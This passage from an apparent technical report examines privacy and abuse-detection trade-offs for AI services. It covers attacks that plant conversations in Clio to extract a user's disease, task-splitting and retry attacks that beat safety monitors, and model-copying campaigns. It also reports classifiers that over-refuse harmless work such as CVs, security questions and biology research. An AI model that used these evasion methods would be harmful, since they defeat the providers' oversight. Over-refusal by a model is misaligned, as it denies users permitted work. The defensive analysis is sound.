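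The attack works less often on larger collections. In tests with Claude models where the attacker knew five of the target's symptoms, it extracted the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The live system also analyses only a sample of a very large number of conversations, so an attacker would have to plant many more. Anthropic acknowledged the risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access.

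In spring 2026, Anthropic widened access by letting three outside research institutions run their own studies through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. It also published the exact outputs the researchers received. Outside testers hired for a privacy audit could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider someone who hears about a planned study and plants conversations beforehand.

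Other developers have comparable systems. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI sorts conversations into preset categories and publishes only totals that cover at least 100 users. Preset categories leave less room for personal details than free text does, but fake accounts can still make up most of the 100. Google's system and Microsoft's analysis of health conversations also try to remove identifying details first. Annamalai and colleagues did not attack these three systems but expect them to have similar weaknesses.

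These protections apply to research on how people use the models. Anthropic says that its employees cannot see raw conversations when they use Clio for this research. For safety work, Tamkin and colleagues report, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In one such investigation, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them, which it could not have done with anonymous summaries alone. The favourable privacy results are therefore weak evidence about privacy in the version of Clio that most resembles shared accounting.

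### Suspicion of people with lawful interests

A patient may ask which doses of a painkiller are dangerous, a journalist may ask how an extremist group recruits, and a security researcher may ask how a piece of malware works. If a service pools requests by topic, it groups these users' requests with those of the people it is looking for.

Suppose 1,000 people ask about a sensitive topic and one of them is planning harm. A detector that flags 90% of dangerous people and 5% of harmless ones will flag about 50 harmless people and probably the dangerous one, so about 98% of those it flags are harmless. If the service has a million users and the detector flags nobody else, the wrongly flagged people are only 0.005% of all users, but they are one in twenty of those with a lawful interest in the topic.

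Tamkin and colleagues compared the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers with another model's ratings and found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged some harmless requests. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with job applications, possibly because a CV contains so much personal information that it resembles an attempt to track someone. They also flagged security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. Pooling helped honest users here because Anthropic could see from the pattern of mistakes what to correct.

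The harm to a user whose requests are pooled depends on how the service responds. The user may never notice an extra check, and a refusal denies them one answer. A lasting flag on an account can affect unrelated requests for months, and the owner cannot correct a record they don't know about. A service can limit this harm by flagging particular requests rather than whole accounts, by making those flags expire, and by never treating interest in a topic as sufficient evidence. Signs of coordination, such as a rare shared template, are better evidence of what someone is doing than the topic of their requests.

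### What each safeguard costs in detection

Short retention limits what staff can read and what a thief can steal. But if the service deletes requests after seven days, it cannot connect two pieces of a task that arrive eight days apart. It can keep summary figures for longer than the requests themselves. Khilar's monitor, for example, compares each week with earlier ones but needs only the averages and past scores from those earlier weeks. The provider can delete the queries once it has calculated these figures, but it then cannot recalculate them if it changes its embedding model.

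Coarse topics reveal less about each person, since "medicine" covers far more people than the name of a rare disease, but they also make coordinated campaigns harder to detect. If people ask independently, the daily count for a topic that averages 100 requests typically varies by about 10, so 50 extra requests stand out. For a topic that averages 10,000, the count varies by about 100, so the same 50 are hard to distinguish from normal variation.

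Storing totals instead of text protects users from curious staff, but it leaves reviewers with no evidence to clear an innocent person or confirm an attack. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot detect rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. A compromise is to keep totals for all traffic and text only for the few requests that have already triggered an alert.

Noise can hide one person's contribution to a count. Suppose that at midnight a service counts the day's requests about a rare topic, adds Laplace noise, and restricts the topic the next day if the result is at least 20. Ben has sent 19 requests and wants to know whether Ann sent one. Nobody else sent any. The table gives the chance of a restriction; a smaller ε means more noise.

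| Requests that day | No noise | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (an ordinary day) | 0% | 0.9% | 22% |
| 19 (Ben alone) | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| 20 (Ben and Ann) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 25 (a coordinated campaign) | 100% | 96% | 70% |

Without noise, Ben can infer from the restriction exactly what Ann did. If he starts with even odds, a restriction at ε = 0.5 makes him only 62% sure that she asked, and one at ε = 0.1 makes him 52% sure. But at ε = 0.1 the service misses 30% of campaigns of this size and restricts the topic after 22% of ordinary days. If all the request numbers and the threshold were ten times as large, the same noise would cause a false restriction after about 0.02% of ordinary days and miss about 0.3% of campaigns. The same noise therefore causes fewer errors on busy topics than on rare ones, where people most need the privacy it provides.

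The protection in this example covers one request on one day. The service can extend it to all of a person's questions that day by counting each account once. A Sybil campaign still raises that count because it uses many accounts. However, at ε = 0.1 per day, the total privacy loss over 30 days can reach 3. A service that checks the count after every request gives Ben many results to combine, so it needs to add enough noise to protect Ann across all of them.

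Noise can also protect summaries. Annamalai and colleagues repeated their attack on URANIA, a differentially private system similar to Clio. At ε = 25, the attacker's answers were right 15–51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50, they were right 58–100% of the time. Both values of ε are far too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so the results are only evidence of protection against this one attack. URANIA's summaries were also less useful, partly because they covered fewer of the topics in the data.

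A service can make side channels harder to read by using the same wording for every refusal and making all requests take equally long. In the clustering monitor, equal timing would slow down the 99% of requests that need no second review. Identical wording doesn't help if an attacker can learn something from the refusal itself. Delaying restrictions until the next day helps more, because many people's requests then contribute to the result, but an attacker keeps receiving answers in the meantime.

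With separated access, analysts see groups under code names, and only a smaller team can look up the accounts. Anthropic processes raw conversations in a restricted environment and lets other staff see only the grouped results. The automatic detector still has all its data, so it catches as much as before, but investigations take longer. Separation doesn't limit what other users can infer, and members of the smaller team can still misuse their access unless someone checks their searches.

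Human review can correct a detector's mistakes before they affect anyone. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic does not automatically punish accounts based on Clio's groups alone. But a reviewer has to read private text, and a campaign continues while cases wait for review. Sensible rules let reviewers open only the requests behind an alarm, require them to record a reason, and let users appeal.

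### What European data-protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers these records whenever they relate to an identifiable person. Replacing names with codes does not exempt a service that can reverse the codes. Article 5 sets three requirements that matter here:

- **Purpose.** A company must collect personal data for specific and legitimate purposes that it states openly, and it may not reuse them in an incompatible way. A log kept to detect split tasks is not automatically available for advertising.
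- **Minimisation.** The data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. If a topic label is enough, the service has no good reason to keep the text.
- **Storage.** The company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires.

The GDPR's recitals, which explain the regulation's aims, recognise fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. A company must still weigh these interests against users' rights. Article 9 adds stricter conditions for information about health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, all of which appear in ordinary conversations with an assistant.

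Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing one answer probably falls below that threshold, but permanently closing an account that holds someone's work might not. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. Under European regulators' guidance, a reviewer must have real power to change the decision, so a person who approves every alarm does not satisfy the rule. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so designers should check the text in force.

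### Sharing indicators between providers

Providers that share information can detect activity spread over several services. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have reportedly agreed to share information about model copying. But if one company wrongly flags a user, sharing can lead the others to repeat the mistake.

Suppose three providers each wrongly flag 0.1% of their users. If all three block anyone on a combined list, a person who uses all three has about a 0.3% chance of losing access to all of them. Requiring two separate flags would reduce this to about three in a million if the mistakes were independent, but they often aren't. For example, a journalist who investigates weapons trafficking asks similar questions everywhere and may look suspicious to all three providers. Copying flags is even worse, because if the second provider flags someone only because the first did, and the first then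 treats this as confirmation, the same mistake counts twice. Each flag should record who observed what and when, and expire unless someone renews it with new evidence.

Exchanging fingerprints of phone numbers or e-mail addresses does not make the people behind them anonymous. There are few enough possible phone numbers that a recipient can compute the fingerprint of every one and look for matches. Queries also leak information. If one provider asks another whether it has seen a certain text, the second learns that somebody probably sent that text to the first.

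Providers can avoid much of this privacy risk by sharing information about methods, such as a rare template or a network of stolen cards, and letting each company search its own records for matches. However, they then can't recognise one person across services, so they will miss some tasks that are split between services.

Sharing scores about individuals also has legal consequences. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a provider that passes on a suspicion score, even if someone else decides whether to block the user.

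## Setting thresholds, responding to alarms and testing the limits

Every detector sometimes flags innocent people, and on a large service even a low error rate affects many of them. Suppose one actor controls 50 of a service's 100,000 weekly active accounts. The alarm threshold and the response to an alarm determine how much the search for those 50 accounts harms the owners of the other 99,950.

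### Why most flags are wrong

A detector that scores each account separately, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, flags about 1,000 innocent accounts every week. Even if it also catches all 50 of the actor's accounts, fewer than 5% of its flags are correct. Banning every flagged account would ban about 20 innocent accounts for each one the actor controls. A ten-minute review of each flag by a person would take 175 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs.

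This is the base-rate problem. When the target accounts are rare, most flags fall on innocent accounts. Only a much lower false-alarm rate helps, because the detector in this example already catches all of the actor's accounts.

| False-alarm rate per account | Innocent accounts flagged | Flags that are right if the detector catches all 50 | Flags that are right if it catches 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
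| 1% | 1,000 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 83% | 71% |

A second, independent sign can lower the false-alarm rate. Suppose the service acts only on flagged accounts that also share a rare template with another flagged account. If 1% of the innocent flagged accounts share one by chance, about ten out of 1,000 remain.

If the service runs one test a week on the whole population, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm in one quiet week out of 100, or about once every two years. Khilar, whose monitor for model copying works this way, advises providers to expect about twice the rate they aimed for. Here that would be 2%, or about one false alarm a year.

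The value of a weekly alarm depends on how common campaigns are. Suppose the test catches a campaign in 90% of the weeks when one is active and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. If campaigns are active in ten weeks out of 100, the service gets nine correct alarms and about two false ones. If they are active in one week out of 100, about two-thirds of the alarms are false. An alarm can also point to many innocent accounts. Khilar estimates that the version of the monitor that examines up to 20 groups would flag about 160 innocent accounts a week on a service with 100,000 accounts. If only 50 of those 100,000 accounts were guilty, the service would also need evidence other than queries.

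Confirming that a weekly false-alarm rate is low takes a long time. In one experiment, Khilar saw no false alarms in 960 windows of harmless traffic, but these came from only 24 weeks. Windows from the same week share news and deadlines, so they are not independent tests. A detector with a true weekly rate of 12% would have about a 5% chance of getting through 24 weeks without a false alarm. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, a provider would need about 300 weeks without a false alarm, or nearly six years.

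False alarms also accumulate. In Khilar's later test, about a quarter of the simulated runs without a campaign produced an alarm within 16 weeks. A running test can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by treating the weekly scores as a series of bets. The provider starts with one imaginary dollar and each week bets part of its money that the score will be unusually high. The alarm sounds at $100. If traffic is normal, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching that amount is at most 1%. But the running test typically caught an undisguised maths campaign in the third week instead of the first, by which time the copier's small model had gained 12.7 percentage points instead of 8.8.

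Designers also need to check what a published rate measures. At one setting, Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. If 100,000 people each have 20 conversations a week, about 29,400 conversations a week would include a refusal. If the refusals are independent, about one user in four would get at least one in a given week.

### A topic cap that an attacker can trigger

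Now suppose the actor wants to disrupt the service. One sensitive topic normally gets 2,000 requests a week, and the service closes it to everyone for a week if the count over the past seven days reaches 2,600. That threshold is far above ordinary variation, since the weekly count typically varies by only about 45 if people ask independently. The actor can still reach it with 600 extra requests, or 12 from each account, and shut out about 2,000 legitimate requests. The actor can keep the topic closed every other week by repeating the attack each time the count recovers. A news story that raises interest by 30% would also close the topic.

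A cap that refuses only the excess does less damage. If the service accepts the first 2,600 requests in each calendar week, 600 extra requests use up the spare capacity without displacing anyone. Each one after that displaces one legitimate request, so the actor needs 1,600 extra requests to turn away half of the legitimate requests and 2,600, still only 52 per account, to turn away all of them.

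The service could instead use 2,600 as a trigger for review and keep the topic open. In a random sample of 100 requests, about 23 would come from the actor, probably enough for a reviewer to notice a shared template or a group of new accounts. The attack then wastes reviewers' time but shuts nobody out. However, a real campaign also keeps receiving answers until the review ends.

The service can also reserve part of the cap for established users, much as quotas protect a shared privacy budget. Suppose accounts with several months of normal paid use send 1,400 of the 2,000 legitimate requests, and newer accounts send the other 600. If the service reserves 1,600 of the 2,600 places for established accounts, an actor with only new accounts can fill the remaining 1,000 places but displace at most 600 legitimate requests. All the displaced requests would come from honest newcomers, and an actor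 with old or rented accounts could still use up the reserved places.

Above 2,600 requests, the service could also answer more slowly or in less detail. A one-minute delay per request barely affects an actor who runs 50 accounts at once, since 12 requests per account take only 12 extra minutes, but a person in the middle of a conversation notices every delay. Less detailed answers are less useful to a harmful campaign, but they also let an attacker deprive specialists of the details they need.

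A review trigger is the safest default, because an attacker gains little by setting it off. A hard cap makes sense only if a few days of unrestricted answers could do more harm than closing the topic, and even then part of it should be reserved.

### Responses in order of harm

As with links between accounts, a more harmful response needs stronger evidence.

| Response | Harm to an innocent user | Evidence needed | Way to appeal |
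|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The service keeps more data about them | An unusual pattern in a topic or group | A request to see or delete the data, where the law allows it |
| Review by a person | A stranger reads private text | An alarm tied to particular requests | A complaint about the reviewer's access |
| Ask for verification | Lost time, or exclusion if they have no accepted document | Several signs that accounts belong together | Another form of proof |
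| Slow down | Delays to all their work | The same signs, with the activity continuing | A report to support, and an automatic end date |
| Restrict | Loss of a function, or weaker answers | Linked requests that together serve a harmful purpose | Review by a person who can restore access |
| Ban | Loss of the account and perhaps of stored work | A link and a violation that a person has confirmed | Review by someone new, and a copy of their data |

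The order can change for a particular user. Someone without an identity document would rather have slower answers than a verification request.

Large providers already use most of these responses. OpenAI runs extra safety checks on some requests about cybersecurity and biology, and these checks delay the answer. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, the checks can temporarily apply to everything it sends to certain models. The company tells users that a notice about the checks doesn't by itself mean they have broken its rules. Users can give feedback on an answer, but this doesn't immediately end the checks on their account.

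Restriction often means an answer from a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company sent suspicious traffic for its GPT-5.3-Codex model to the older GPT-5.2, and let affected users regain access by verifying their identity. OpenAI recognised that verification would not suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, applicants for verification may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they plan, and approval is not automatic.

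Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 as deliberately conservative and acknowledges that they sometimes stop harmless technical work. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic said requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research. Anthropic planned to give them access through a trusted programme.

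The harm from a restriction also depends on the accounting unit. A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models can attach a code that identifies the user to each request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may then suspend only the user whose activity crosses a threshold, after human review and warnings. Without such codes, it may suspend the whole business. Customers who need access back before the seven-day period ends can contact support.

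Few owners of banned accounts appeal. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the appeals and only 0.4% of the bans, but it still affected tens of thousands of accounts. In the previous six months, Anthropic had overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. These figures cover bans for all reasons, and some appeals probably concern bans from an earlier period. The error rate can't be inferred from them, because fraudsters with thousands of accounts have little reason to appeal, and some innocent users give up without appealing.

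Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that banned users can still log in to reach an appeal form and, in most cases, export their data. If the company has paused an organisation, a member in good standing can ask for a review. A service that acts on linked accounts should also tell users the general reason for the link, such as a shared payment card, because they cannot dispute a link they don't know about. The notice should not explain how the detector works. After a successful appeal, the service should delete the mistaken link and recheck the other accounts in the group so that the next alarm doesn't flag the same people.

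### Slowing a suspected group at random

Khilar also proposes a test that relies on the provider's own coin tosses instead of a threshold learned from past traffic. The provider slows a suspected group in randomly chosen periods and checks whether its work moves to other accounts. According to the joint US advisory on model copying, some campaigns switch to other routes automatically, which this test could reveal. It works as follows:

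1. Before starting, the provider chooses the suspected group, a separate set of accounts to watch and the quantity to measure. In Khilar's simulation, the provider watched the 50 accounts whose queries varied most like the group's, and counted their requests on the campaign's subject.
2. For each of 12 weeks, the provider tosses a coin to decide whether to slow the group. At least one week must be slowed and one normal, which leaves 2¹² − 2 = 4,094 possible schedules.
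3. The provider compares how many requests the watched accounts sent in slowed and normal weeks. It repeats the comparison with a one-week delay, in case the work moves later, and keeps the larger difference.
4. It calculates the same figure for all 4,094 schedules, using the traffic it actually recorded. If slowing the group had no effect on the watched accounts, the real schedule is unlikely to produce one of the largest differences.

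Suppose the watched accounts send an average of 900 maths questions in slowed weeks and 400 in normal ones. If only 20 of the 4,094 schedules give a difference of 500 or more, a result this large would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time. Changes in ordinary traffic don't invalidate this figure, because they don't affect the coin tosses.

In 120 simulated runs in which the watched accounts did not react, the test gave one false alarm at the 1% level. When the suspected group contained about half of the campaign's accounts, the test detected every campaign that moved its work in the same week or the next. Campaigns that dropped the work instead of moving it lost 40% of their output. In the largest population, the suspected group contained all 50 of the campaign's accounts, so it had no others to move its work to.

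Legitimate teams also move work when an account slows down. Khilar simulated a team of 20 accounts with automatic failover, in which software passes work from a slow account to a free one. With half of the accounts in the suspected group, the test raised an alarm in 82–98% of runs. The test can detect that accounts share work, but not whether the work is harmful.

A provider therefore needs to know how common failover is among its customers. Suppose that of 100 suspected groups, 10 are campaigns that move their work, 30 are legitimate teams with failover and 60 are unrelated users. If the test flags every campaign and 90% of the teams, it raises 10 correct alarms and about 27 false ones. The provider should then ask the account owners for an explanation, which a legitimate team can easily give.

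The test takes twelve weeks, and in that time a campaign that moves all its slowed work could collect nearly 20,000 answers at the simulated rate of 1,640 a week. Fewer periods would save time, but the test needs at least seven to reach the 1% level, because six allow only 62 schedules. The test also slows legitimate accounts in the suspected group. At the accuracy Khilar measured for populations of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts, it would slow about 16 to 42 of them for each campaign detected. The test is best used on a few important cases where other evidence already points to a campaign.

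Random suggestions in answers may offer a quicker test. In a simpler simulation, each answer ended with one of four equally useful follow-up suggestions, chosen at random. If one account's suggestions later appeared in other accounts' requests, the accounts were probably sharing answers. Khilar found that, within four weeks, this method detected 62% of campaigns that took 10% of their later requests from the suggestions. It never detected campaigns that used a fixed list of requests, and it flagged legitimate teams that shared answers as often as campaigns that shared them.

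### A checklist for testing a limit

| Check | Symptom of neglect |
|---|---|
| State the accounting unit and why it tracks the actor | An actor starts from zero with each new account, or one user's behaviour shuts out a whole company |
| Test with fresh identities | The limit works in tests where attackers keep their accounts, then fails in use |
| Allow repeated attempts | The first attempt usually fails, but most attackers succeed after a few more |
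| Include legitimate users who ask for the same things | Tests show few false alarms, then specialists complain |
| Protect the calibration data | The threshold creeps up and alarms stop |
| Measure refusals by group | The average looks good while one profession can't do its work |
| Rehearse depletion | Staff first hear of an attack from the users it has shut out |

A defense that holds in a test with single attempts can fail when the attacker is allowed to retry. If a request passes with probability a and an attacker may try R times, the chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − (1 − a)ᴿ, assuming the attempts are independent. Suppose an attacker splits a task into four pieces and each request passes half the time. The attacker completes the task 6% of the time with one attempt per piece and 88% of the time with up to five.

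Sun and colleagues saw a similar jump in an experiment designed to favour the defender. With one attempt per piece, attackers succeeded 8.75% of the time against a monitor that looked for suspicious wording, and never against one that recorded which functions it had already released. With a second attempt, success rose to almost 99% against both. Retries also weaken a defence that recognises returning honest users. They calculate that, under the most favourable pattern of use, a defender who may refuse 1% of the matching honest requests can stop every single-attempt attack, but attackers succeed 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

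A service can make attempts more expensive by charging for requests it refuses. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company charges for some requests that its safety classifiers refuse before the model produces any output, including those refused by the distillation classifier. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks. Honest users also pay when a classifier wrongly refuses their requests, so a service that adopts this rule should refund mistaken charges.

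Testing on ordinary traffic can miss serious harm to specialists, because few ordinary requests ask for the functions they need. Sun and colleagues tested a running-summary monitor on new kinds of tasks. It reduced attack success to 2.54% and refused only 0.075% of unrelated requests, but it also refused 64.73% of honest requests for the same functions that the attacker needed. If one honest request in 1,000 asks for such a function, the overall refusal rate for honest requests is only about 0.14%.

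*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a similar difference for Claude Fable 5, a commercial model. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall score on one set of benchmarks only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

Calibration data need protection because a few weeks of undetected abuse can set the threshold. Khilar points out that a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms is the score that 99% of past windows stayed below. If an undetected campaign raised the scores in more than 1% of those windows, its scores determine the threshold, however long the history is. Providers should investigate whenever the current threshold drifts from one set on older, trusted data.

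Staff could rehearse an attack that uses up the topic cap described above by sending 600 harmless requests from test accounts. They should record which users the service turns away, how long it takes anyone to notice and how long it takes to reopen the topic. They should also check what affected users see, since users may never complain about a refusal that looks like a technical fault. Replaying recorded traffic on a copy of the service avoids turning away real customers, but it doesn't test whether the people on duty would recognise the attack.
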